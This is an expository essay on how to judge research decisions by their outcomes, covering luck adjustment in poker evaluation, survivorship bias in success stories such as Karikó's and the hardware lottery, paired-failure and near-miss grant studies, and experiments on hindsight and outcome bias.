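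*Beyond Chance* also shows how misleading the top of a ranking can be. Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked players who had played at least 1,000 hands by their average winnings per hand. Of the top tenth in the first six months, 13.6% were in the top tenth again in the next six, but 12.3% fell to the bottom tenth. Chance alone would put 10% in each. Players who take big risks or play few hands tend to have very high or very low averages. The researchers then divided each player's average by its standard error, a measure of how far luck could have moved it. With this ranking, 20.7% of the top tenth stayed there and only 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth.

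Earlier winnings predicted later winnings much better in larger samples. For individual players, earlier winnings per hand explained about 2% of the variation in later winnings. When the researchers pooled players into a hundred groups by earlier performance, with about two million hands per group, the figure was 67%.

The essay is therefore right about single outcomes and short records, especially among people of similar ability. It also claims that people working on AI cannot tell when to change direction, but this does not follow from the poker comparison, because even a poker player has evidence besides her winnings to judge by.

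Suppose a poker player and her opponent each bet their last $50 when she has an 80% chance of winning, and she loses on the final card. Her result is −$50, but before that card her expected gain was 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $50 = $30. The final card left her $80 below that expected gain, and adding the $80 back gives a luck-adjusted result of +$30.

Researchers evaluate poker programs with the method in *AIVAT* (2016), which makes adjustments of this kind for the cards and for players' decisions whose probabilities are known. The adjustments average out to zero, so they remove some of the luck without favouring either side. They cut the standard deviation of results to about a third, so about a tenth of the data is enough for the same statistical significance. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a larger gain from one implementation, with 5,000 adjusted hands as precise as about 150,000 raw ones. Needing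 fewer hands is useful because matches against people are slow. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) notes that testing the poker program Libratus took four professionals 20 days.

Research doesn't have known odds like poker does, so an evaluator who tried to adjust a project's result for luck would have to estimate the odds herself. Her errors could easily be larger than the luck she removed. Still, the poker results show how much information an outcome alone leaves out.

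### When outcomes are good evidence

In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its result. Their earlier work suggests that the answer depends on what the decision maker and the judge each knew. There, they treat a result as a clue to what the decision maker knew, so it is useless to a judge who already knows all of that. It is most useful when the decision maker knew much more than the judge, particularly if the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge.

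A funder's public report may describe a failed project as a reasonable gamble with a 10% chance of success. Without seeing the reviewers' comments, an outsider cannot rule out that the reviewers put the chance at 1%. A run of such failures would be good evidence that the stated odds were too high.

An outcome can also teach the decision maker something for next time. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. Someone who does not know what proportion of the cards are red learns a little from each draw, but someone who knows the deck is ordinary and replaces each card learns nothing. Research is usually more like drawing from the unknown deck. When the bacteria team found its compound, the funder had reason to be more optimistic about screening soil bacteria, even though the success did not make its original decision any wiser.

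Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that Hershey and Baron's case rests on a probabilistic version of a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent. In this setting the fallacy would be to reason that bad decisions tend to have bad outcomes, that this outcome was bad, and that the decision was therefore probably bad. The objection holds against a judge who stops there. But Bayes' rule also requires her to ask how often good decisions lead to the same outcome. For Maria's long shots the answer is 96% of the time, which is why one failure barely changes the verdict. (In practice people tend to give chance too little weight, as Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, found in experiments.)

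Weak evidence can still be worth acting on when someone has to choose. If one of two officers is good and the other poor, and only one has had a hit, the agency would be right about two times in three to promote that one. Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) similarly conclude that an organisation trying to select the more able of two people does best to favour whoever does well early, even when noise is much larger than the difference in ability. This also makes the effects of early luck last, so a policy that is sensible for the organisation can disadvantage someone who was only unlucky at the start.

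Repeated success is stronger evidence. From even odds, two hits in two projects would raise the probability that Maria is a good selector to 80%, and three in three would raise it to 89%. But this assumes that each hit is a separate test of her skill. Suppose her first hit attracts such strong applicants that any officer in her position would have a 10% chance of another. A second hit is then no evidence of her skill, and the probability stays at 67%. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) show in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that lasting differences can appear between people who started out the same when past outcomes drive present ones. A hit in a new field, with new collaborators, would be better evidence of Maria's judgement than one that grew out of her first.

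Intermediate results can help even more, because they arrive often. Suppose half of a good selector's projects pass a laboratory test in their first year, compared with a quarter of a poor selector's, and that 8% of the projects that pass become hits. The final hit rates are still 4% and 2%, but the agency could tell the two officers apart with about 55 projects each instead of 1,140. This works only if the test measures something that matters for the final result, and it would stop working if officers began to choose projects merely because they were likely to pass.

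The reason a project failed can reveal more about the person who chose it than the fact that it failed. Suppose that 25% of a poor selector's failures come from a flaw that a search of the published literature would have revealed, compared with 5% of a good selector's. If Maria's project failed because of such a flaw, the probability that she is a good selector falls from 50% to 16%. If it failed for any other reason, the probability rises to 55%, because she avoided a mistake that poor selectors make more often. An agency that recorded only that the project failed would estimate the probability at 49.5% in both cases.

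## Why the visible successes are a biased sample

The agency that employs Maria knows how many projects she has backed. Readers of a success story rarely have that information. Many people try something, a few succeed, and a writer studies those few to find out what they have in common. If most of them were stubborn, the writer may conclude that stubbornness leads to success, without checking how stubborn everyone else was. This is survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only the cases that lasted or succeeded. (Studies that trace an invention back to its sources share the problem, since they also start from a success.)

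A writer who studies only winners can learn what share of them had a trait, but a person deciding whether to copy the trait needs to know what share of people with it won. Suppose 900 of 1,000 projects have stubborn leaders, and 2% of projects succeed whether the leader is stubborn or not. Then 18 of the 20 winners have stubborn leaders, because most leaders are stubborn.

### Bold and cautious projects

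A trait can also raise the chance of success and still be a bad choice. Suppose a funder backs 500 bold projects and 500 cautious ones, with these results:

| | Bold | Cautious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeed | 20 (4%) | 5 (1%) |
| Fail, at a cost of 1 each | 300 (60%) | 25 (5%) |
| Yield nothing | 180 (36%) | 470 (94%) |

Bold projects make up 20 of the 25 winners, or 80%, so a book about the winners would probably recommend boldness. Whether boldness pays depends on V, the value of a success:

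average bold project = 0.04V − 0.60

average cautious project = 0.01V − 0.05

The bold project is better only if 0.03V is more than 0.55, so V, the value of a success, must be more than about 18. If a success is worth 10, the average bold project loses 0.20 and the average cautious one gains 0.05. Readers could not tell from the book which kind of project is better, because 80% of the winners would be bold whatever a success was worth.

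Studying more than the winners may not help if the failed projects have disappeared. Suppose the 325 projects that failed have closed, and an evaluator surveys the 675 that remain. If each success is worth 10, the surviving bold projects have an average value of 1.00 and the surviving cautious ones 0.11. Although boldness is the worse choice, it looks more than nine times as good as caution in this survey.

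Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) describes this problem in business. The companies that people can observe are those that survived when many others did not, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful survivors. In Denrell's model, a risky practice can therefore seem to improve performance even if it has no effect on average.

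Suppose half of all companies follow a risky plan that brings a profit or loss of 3, and the other half follow a safe plan that brings a profit or loss of 1, each with equal odds of profit and loss. Both plans average zero. If a loss of 3 bankrupts a company, every surviving company with the risky plan has made a profit of 3, while the companies with the safe plan all survive and average zero. Anyone who compared only the survivors would recommend the risky plan.

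The same thing can happen with careers. Organisations promote managers who do well and remove those who do badly, so ambitious managers may copy risks that ended other people's careers, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) article on Denrell's work. Denrell says that statistical techniques could correct for the missing failures, but that people don't use them.

Bold projects can still be worth choosing, because the value of research is often heavy-tailed, whereas the example gave every success the same value. If 99 successes in 100 are worth 10 and the other is worth 2,000, the average success is worth 29.9. This is well above 18, so the bold projects are the better choice.

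But even a complete record of failures might not reveal this. If 20 bold projects succeed, there is about an 82% chance (0.99^20) that none of them is worth 2,000. An evaluator who had counted every failure would then find that the bold projects had lost 100 in total, and might advise the funder to stop funding them.

### Katalin Karikó's persistence

Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian-born biochemist, spent decades trying to make medicines from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. In May 1994 two parts of the University of Pennsylvania rejected her proposal in nearly identical letters, according to West Side Spirit's *The Message of Messenger RNA*. Billy Penn reports that when she could not find funding, the university demoted her and took her off the path to a full professorship. In 2005 she and her colleague Drew Weissman published a way to modify mRNA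 that made it usable in vaccines. Their work helped make the COVID-19 vaccines possible, and they won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

Many writers treated Karikó's prize as a lesson about character. Fortune (2023) quoted the view that "persistence can pay off in the end". An opinion piece in Newsday called the prize "a testament to the power of perseverance in science" and added that the vaccines might never have arrived if scientists like her had given up.

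That may be true, but it shows only that persistence was necessary for this success. Anyone who succeeds after decades of rejection must have persisted, however rarely persistence leads to success. To judge persistence as a policy, an evaluator would need to know what happened to other scientists who kept working on ideas their colleagues had dismissed.

A few hints suggest that this group was large. Karikó's rejection letters referred to "many more meritorious proposals than we could possibly fund", and some of the other rejected applicants presumably persisted too. Karikó said that people usually leave after a demotion like hers. Those who leave are also missing from the story, and some of them might have succeeded if they had stayed. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, she was one of several people who kept working on mRNA when many others thought it a clinical dead end.

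Chance also played a part, since Karikó met Weissman in 1997 while both were copying research papers. Pederson's *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* describes their work as an example of both serendipity and persistence, and notes that it had earlier roots. An equally persistent scientist who had not happened to meet Weissman might have had a different career.

A success this large could still justify many failures. Suppose 10,000 scientists each devoted a career to an idea their colleagues had given up on, and only one succeeded, saving a million lives that nobody else would have saved. That is an average of 100 lives per career, which a funder might reasonably consider an excellent result. The scientists would find it much less attractive, since 9,999 of them would risk the demotion without getting the prize. The story is therefore a better argument for funding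 unpopular research than for staying in it without funding.

### The neural-network researchers and the hardware lottery

A similar story comes from artificial intelligence. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and people train it by adjusting the connections between the units until it gives good answers. For decades most AI researchers thought this approach unpromising. Then in 2012 a network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than earlier programs on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and neural networks soon became the main approach in the field. In the familiar version of the story, a few researchers kept believing in a good idea until everyone else saw that they were right.

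*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts much more weight on the machines. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. In Hooker's account, most of the algorithms behind modern neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s. One was backpropagation, a method for working out how to adjust a network's connections, and researchers had invented it in 1963 and then reinvented it twice.

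The computers of the time were poorly suited to these algorithms. Training a network with many layers requires enormous numbers of simple multiplications, ideally done all at once. A central processing unit (CPU) can carry out complicated instructions, but it mostly handles them one after another and fetches its data through a single narrow channel. Several groups built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many suited other kinds of AI, and there was no consumer market to fund their development.

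The solution was the graphics processing unit (GPU), which manufacturers sold for video games and animation. GPUs happen to be very good at doing many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

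Symbolic AI was an earlier winner of the lottery. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which apply logical rules to a store of knowledge. Their favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logic but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker argues that it is hard to separate the popularity of the symbolic approach from this advantage.

The neural-network researchers had both insight and luck. They had argued since the early 1980s that their approach needed massively parallel machines, but they could hardly have planned for gamers to pay for the hardware. Charles Babbage also had the right idea when he designed a programmable computer in 1837. Nobody ever built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough, and others had to rediscover his ideas a century later.

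Hooker's argument also has a selection problem. She chooses historical cases in which hardware mattered and does not count the ideas that succeeded on unsuitable machines. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The arrival of GPUs does not by itself explain why neural networks did better than other methods that could have used GPUs. Her cases still show that a failed idea may have been a good one, and that its supporters' judgement may have been as sound as the winners'.

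Hardware is not entirely a matter of luck either, since researchers can influence its design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes this point and recommends that they develop algorithms for new machines before these are widely available. But success also influences hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind most current language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. An approach that succeeded partly because it suited the available hardware would then be more likely to succeed again, much as early citations attract later ones.

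*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) includes some of the researchers left out of stories about the few who persisted and succeeded. The study covers all 5,359 researchers who published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, whether or not they later became famous, and follows their papers at the same conferences until 2022. It measures persistence by comparing the text of each researcher's new papers with that of their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

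Before 2013, persistence had almost no relationship with how often a researcher's papers were cited. From 2013 onwards, an extra ten points of persistence was associated with a fall of about two percentile points in citation rank. More persistent researchers published more, by about 0.3 papers a year for every ten points. Many of them were presumably persisting with the statistical methods that neural networks were replacing, and few magazine profiles are written about that kind of persistence.

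These are correlations, and persistence explains only a small part of the differences in citations. Only researchers who published at the conferences in at least two different years have a persistence score, so the main citation analysis covers only about half of the original group. Bao and colleagues report that their conclusions survive checks for survivorship bias. But the sample still excludes researchers who gave up on neural networks before 2003 or never got a paper into either conference.

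### Pairing successes with failures

The simplest remedy for survivorship bias is to study failures as well as successes. In the earlier example, 80% of the winners were bold, but so were 92% of the costly failures (300 of 325). An evaluator who compared the two groups would no longer see boldness as a mark of success.

Project SAPPHO, which began at the University of Sussex in 1968, was an early attempt to compare failed industrial innovations with successful ones. Robertson (1973) reports in *Information flow and industrial innovation* that between 60% and 90% of new products and processes failed, depending on the industry and market. Yet when the Sussex researchers reviewed earlier work, they found almost no studies of failures. They also found what Freeman (1971), in *Diffusion of Technical Innovation*, calls a "strong mythologising process" in accounts of successful innovations and inventors.

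The researchers therefore looked for pairs of companies that had tried to sell similar innovations in the same market, where one had succeeded and the other had failed. They usually judged success by market share. They identified about 50 pairs in the chemical and scientific-instrument industries and finished studying 29. They typically held three to six interviews for each side of a pair, and spoke to outsiders such as customers to check what the companies had told them.

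Only a few of the 201 measures distinguished the successes from the failures. Nearly all the companies, successful or not, had organised research departments, formed project teams, took out patents and tried to forecast results. A book about only the successful companies could have presented any of these practices as a secret of success. Company size, growth rate and formal management techniques also had no consistent relationship with success.

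Five differences did form a pattern:

- The successful companies understood their users' needs much better.
- They paid more attention to marketing.
- They did their development work more efficiently, though not necessarily faster, and fixed faults before launch.
- They made better use of outside technology and scientific advice.
- The people in charge were usually more senior and had more authority.

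These findings are more useful than a list of traits that winners share, but the evidence is limited. If none of the 201 measures had anything to do with success, a test with a 5% rate of false alarms would still flag about ten of them. The interviewees also knew how their projects had turned out, and a company whose product sold well may find it easy to believe that it understood its customers. Freeman acknowledges that the selection of pairs was not random and might be biased. A failure had to be visible enough for the researchers to find it, so projects that companies had quietly abandoned were probably underrepresented. (Scientists leave many null results unpublished, which creates a similar gap.)

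Pairing also cannot show how often a trait leads to success, because the researchers choose equal numbers of successes and failures. It can't even show that a trait lowers the chance of success. Bold projects were more common among the costly failures than among the winners, yet they succeeded four times as often as cautious ones. Comparing only the winners and the costly failures leaves out the 650 projects that yielded nothing, most of which were cautious.

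### Following scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Another approach is to define the group before anyone knows who will succeed, then follow everyone in it. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) did this with junior scientists who applied for R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. These grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. The study compared 561 scientists who narrowly won a grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on eleven characteristics, including earlier publications and citations.

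The researchers first looked at scientists who stayed in the NIH system, defined as those who later applied for or received another NIH grant. Over the next ten years, the near-miss group and the narrow winners published about the same number of papers. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The near-miss group did better even though they received an average of $0.29 million less from the NIH in that period.

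Rejection drives some scientists away. In the year after the decision, the share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower in the near-miss group. If the weaker scientists had dropped out, the average would have risen without anyone improving, so a higher average does not by itself show that rejection makes scientists stronger.

To test this, Wang and colleagues removed scientists from the narrow winners until the same share remained in both groups. They removed those with the fewest highly cited papers but the most papers overall, which raised the winners' hit rate as much as possible. The near-miss group still had a higher hit rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that dropout may explain part of the difference, but probably not all, and that the setback itself seems to have improved the work of those who stayed.

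The test is demanding if rejection only adds some departures to those that would have happened anyway. It's less convincing if different kinds of people leave the two groups. Suppose each group starts with 100 scientists of the same range of ability. Thirty narrow winners leave for reasons unrelated to ability, while the 40 weakest scientists leave the near-miss group. Removing the ten weakest remaining winners leaves 60 people in each group. The near-miss group now consists of its best 60 scientists, who average the 70th percentile of ability, while the remaining winners average about the 57th. The near-miss group would therefore do better even if rejection had taught them nothing.

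The result also depends on whether the scientists who left are counted. Suppose that 90 of every 100 narrow winners and 79 of every 100 near-miss scientists stay, and that those who stay publish 20 papers each while those who leave publish none. At the hit rates above, the near-miss group would produce about 254 highly cited papers and the winners about 239. The near-miss group's advantage is then 21% per paper but only 6% per scientist who started. A junior scientist who has just been rejected does not yet know whether she will stay, so the second figure is more relevant to her.

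*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* is a later replication that uses data from several funders and models that account for who chooses to reapply. Among applicants close to the funding line, those who had won early funding had nearly the same citation rates after the later application as those who had missed out. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that the team found little robust evidence across funders that rejection makes researchers stronger. If rejected scientists are more likely to reapply when their recent work has gone well, those who reapply will look stronger than the winners even if rejection did not help them.

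## How knowing the result distorts the verdict

An evaluator who has tracked down every failed project still has to judge the decisions behind them, usually knowing how each one turned out. That knowledge can mislead her in two ways. Hindsight bias is believing, once the result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is rating the same decision more highly because it turned out well.

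Suppose Clara and Joan both review the failed search for a plant extract that kills the wheat fungus. The original reviewers gave the project one chance in ten. Clara never looks up that figure and, because of hindsight bias, concludes that anyone could have seen the chance was nearer one in fifty. Joan knows and accepts the figure, but she still rates the decision lower because the project failed, which is called outcome bias. Showing Clara the original figure might correct her mistake, but it wouldn't correct Joan's.

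### Misjudging the odds

The classic experiments on hindsight are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the event had ended. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

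In one version of the experiment, students who were not told the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them a 57.2% chance. Reading that the Gurkhas had won similarly raised students' estimates of the Gurkhas' chances from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 comparisons Fischhoff made across four events, participants gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

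Some of this increase could be sensible, since someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare. Fischhoff gave 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their answers should have matched those of uninformed students, but they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. Students who were asked to guess how uninformed people had answered did little better.

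People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not. If a project succeeds, a grant reviewer who gave it one chance in ten could sincerely remember having been more hopeful.

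Errors of this size could easily change the verdict on a grant. On average, the reports in Fischhoff's original experiment multiplied an outcome's odds by 1.96. Suppose a project costs $3 million and has a 10% chance of a benefit worth $30 million, so it just breaks even in expectation. If knowing the result shifted an evaluator's odds by the same factor, she would put the chance at about 18% after a success and about 5% after a failure. The expected benefit would then look like $5.4 million or $1.6 million, and the same grant would seem either a bargain or a waste. (The factor comes from students judging wars, riots and psychiatric cases, so it may be different for grant reviewers.)

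Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, found a clear bias in 2021, but two later attempts failed. In one of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the result. All their comparisons combined showed an effect in the expected direction, but only about a fifth as large as in the successful replication. The two failures may not be independent evidence, because both also looked at symptoms of depression and describe their main result in almost identical words. Hindsight bias probably exists, but its size seems to vary a great deal.

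### Rating luck as judgement

Joan's mistake is harder to isolate, because a researcher has to rule out both hindsight bias and the legitimate use of a result as a clue to what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey ruled out both by telling participants the probabilities.

In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who had the operation died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. Students were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking, and they rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

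Across all the matched cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher than those that turned out badly. This may understate the bias, because each student rated both versions and many repeated an answer they remembered giving earlier. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have counted, and seven said no. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcome, but all four had still rated successes higher.

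The students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than they did, or blamed him for clumsy surgery, so in a later experiment Baron and Hershey told participants that he had no further relevant information and did not carry out the procedure himself. They also used ratings only from people who said that outcomes should not count. Success still raised the average rating by about 3 points on a scale from −30 to 30, and the doctor's predicted future competence by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These effects are small, but the outcome should have made no difference. One participant explained that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

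The bias was larger for simple gambles, where participants read that a fair roulette wheel would settle the result. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On the scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he turned the gamble down, they rated his choice 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A funder who rejects a proposal may likewise be judged more harshly if another funder backs it and it succeeds.

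Baron and Hershey's last experiment tested whether luck would outweigh evidence of good judgement. Students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both, where a red card would win them $20 each. The ordinary deck was half red, and the mystery deck had an unknown mix. The classmate first tried the mystery deck, drawing red in one version and black in another, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, because it suggests that the mystery deck has few reds, but not after a red one.

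The classmate who drew black therefore chose better. But the ordinary deck then gave each classmate the same colour again, so the better chooser lost twice and the other won twice. Of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that classmate decide for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

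In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat a rating they had given to another version. The table gives the average ratings from both studies on the scale from −3 to 3.

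| Study | Who chose the operation | It succeeded | It failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baron and Hershey | Doctor | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Psychologists often express such gaps as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. In the replication, d was 1.10 for the doctor's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. If ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 1.10 would mean that about 78% of the time, someone who read about a success would rate the doctor's decision higher than someone who read about a failure.

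The effect also appeared among people who said outcomes should not count, with a d of 0.64. This group had only 44 participants, so the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Most of the others thought the outcome should count. Their view would be reasonable if they doubted they knew everything the doctor knew, but the case gave them no particular reason to doubt it. An organisation that wants its evaluators to set luck aside may first have to convince them that they should.

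Neither study included people who rated the bypass decision without knowing the result, so the experiments cannot show whether success makes people too generous or failure makes them too harsh. Outcome bias may be weaker for other kinds of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, which was preregistered, tested whether chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems and did not find the effect in its main analysis.

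### Punishing bad luck when effort is visible

In most of these experiments, participants had nothing to lose by answering carelessly. *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) used real money. It paired students as, in effect, a worker and a boss. The worker could make an effort by spending money to improve the boss's chance of winning a prize, and luck decided the rest. The boss saw exactly how much the worker had spent and could then pay to punish the worker.

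Bosses punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. If effort followed a bell curve, that would be about the gap between an average worker and one in the bottom tenth. When bosses had to decide on punishments before learning the result, they responded twice as strongly to effort, so knowing the result had made them worse at using the information that mattered, which was how hard the worker had tried.

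Disappointment at losing the prize cannot fully explain this. Brownback and Kuhn also recruited outsiders who had no stake in the prize and had to pay to punish anyone, and these outsiders punished bad luck just as heavily. An outside review panel may therefore have the same bias.

Luck also changed people's opinion of the worker. Outsiders saw one round and guessed the worker's average effort over all rounds. A bad result lowered their guesses as much as a drop of 0.25 standard deviations in visible effort. This is much less than 1.4 standard deviations, so lower opinions of unlucky workers probably explain only part of the punishment.

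Some of the workers could choose whether the boss saw the result before deciding on a punishment. They were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal it. Research teams have a similar advantage over funders when they can decide which results to announce and when.

### Judging papers and inventions

Scientific findings can seem obvious in hindsight too. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1977 experiment in which Slovic and Fischhoff gave people descriptions of scientific studies. Those who were also told the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to recur if the study were repeated, than those who considered the same results only as possibilities.

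Knowing the result can deprive a successful researcher of credit. Patent offices reject inventions that would have been obvious to a skilled person, but examiners judge obviousness after seeing the solution. Tan (2022), in *The Road Not Taken*, argues that once one technical path has worked, it is hard to appreciate the good reasons there were for trying others. The risk of underrating an invention should be greatest in less familiar areas, where inventors had more uncertainty to overcome and the solution was harder to foresee.

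Tan's evidence comes from accepted and rejected patent applications, including cases in which an examiner called an invention obvious, the applicant objected and the examiner reversed the decision. These reversals are a useful sign of error because the same examiner changed her mind. But the applicant might have won by supplying a missing fact or by being persistent, so a reversal does not prove that hindsight caused the first judgment.

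Hindsight makes both the funder and the inventor look foolish after a failure, but it affects them differently after a success. If the success seems to have been likely all along, the funder seems to have made a safe and sensible choice, while the inventor seems to have done something easy.

Peer reviewers also respond to results. In a randomised trial, Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent reviewers one of two nearly identical versions of a paper, and those who received the version with a positive result were more likely to favour it. A positive result does not make a study better designed than another with the same methods, though a journal might have some reason to prefer it, since doctors can use a treatment that works. So a scientist whose careful study finds nothing can do worse in peer review for the same reason as the doctor whose patient died.

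### How a story supplies the causes

Fischhoff suggests that people fit a result into what they already know so quickly that they do not notice their view changing. In his experiments, knowing the result changed which facts people thought were important. Students read in a description of the Gurkha war that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those told that the British had won could see the early defeats as useful lessons, and they rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas had won.

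Writers of success stories do the same thing on purpose. Suppose the leader of the bacteria team spent two years collecting soil from a single valley, against her colleagues' advice. If the compound turns up there, a writer can say she had an instinct for soil, and if nothing turns up, that she stubbornly refused to look elsewhere. Both sound like explanations, but the writer could not have known which to use until the result came in.

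A result seems more inevitable when people have an explanation for it. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Wong gave people findings about teaching methods, some real and some reversed. The findings seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation. In a 1980 study, people saw data showing that taking risks made firefighters better, or worse, at their job, and explained why. They still believed in the link after the researchers told them the data were fake. A reader who later learns that the bacteria team was mostly lucky may also keep believing in the leader's instinct.

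Hindsight bias also makes it harder to learn from the past. If a funder remembers each surprise as something it half expected, it has little reason to revise the beliefs behind its mistaken expectations. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) calls this a form of overconfidence, in which people are unprepared for the many surprises ahead because the past seems to have held none.

### Reducing the bias

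Asking people to ignore the result does not help much, as Fischhoff found in his experiments with students. A funder can guard against faulty memory by writing down its probabilities when it makes a grant. But participants in the outcome bias experiments had the probabilities in front of them and still rated decisions more highly when they turned out well.

The most studied technique for reducing hindsight bias is to consider how things could have turned out differently. In the 1977 experiment on scientific findings, explaining how a study could have had the opposite result reduced the bias but did not remove it. The exercise can also backfire. Sanna and colleagues (2002) asked people for either two or ten thoughts about how the Gurkha war could have ended differently. People asked for two then thought the alternative more likely, while those asked for ten thought it less likely, apparently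 because they found the task hard and took that as a sign that the alternative was far-fetched. An evaluator might therefore list only two plausible ways the bacteria project could have failed.

Munnich and colleagues' own experiments look encouraging but are hard to interpret. They gave 112 online workers and 166 psychology students descriptions of four published studies. One group did not learn the results, another did, and a third also received an explanation. All participants had to explain how a different result could have occurred. Afterwards, the three groups differed little in how surprising they found the results or how likely they thought a repeat of the study would get the same result. Munnich and colleagues speculate that imagining a different result had removed the bias. But they had no comparison group that skipped this step, so the bias may have been too weak to detect even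 without it.

Another approach is to focus on the decision maker's reasons. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Sezer and others (2016) in which outcome bias shrank when people considered the decision maker's intentions before giving a rating. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a bad result from the decision maker's point of view at the time, although they did not test this.

Hiding the result has stronger support. In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, it doubled the influence of effort on punishments. Results-blind review, in which reviewers assess a study before they see its findings, uses the same idea. However, when Brownback and Kuhn let bosses decide whether to see the result before choosing a punishment, nearly 90% looked if it was free, and 30% were willing to pay. So a funder that wants to judge its past decisions without knowing how they turned out would probably need someone else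 to remove the results from the files.

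## Whether the discovery would have been made anyway

An evaluator who avoids both hindsight bias and outcome bias can still give a team too much credit, because somebody else might soon have made the same discovery. In the wheat example, a chemical company would have started selling the same compound two years later, so the bacteria team added two years of better harvests rather than twenty. Counterfactual impact is often easiest to measure as time gained, which is how much sooner people got a benefit than they would have without the discoverer.

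### Time gained

Suppose a discovery is worth 100 a year for 50 years, until something better replaces it. Its total value is 5,000. If a rival would have made the same discovery two years later, people would still have had 48 years of benefit, worth 4,800. The discoverer therefore added

5,000 − 4,800 = 2 × 100 = 200

or 4% of the total.

Slow adoption need not change how much value a delay would lose. Suppose nobody uses the discovery for its first ten years, and it is then worth 100 a year until year 50. The total falls to 4,000, but a two-year delay would still reduce it by 200, because people would start using the discovery two years later and it would still be replaced in year 50. An evaluator who looked only at the first two years after the discovery would wrongly conclude that making it earlier had gained nothing.

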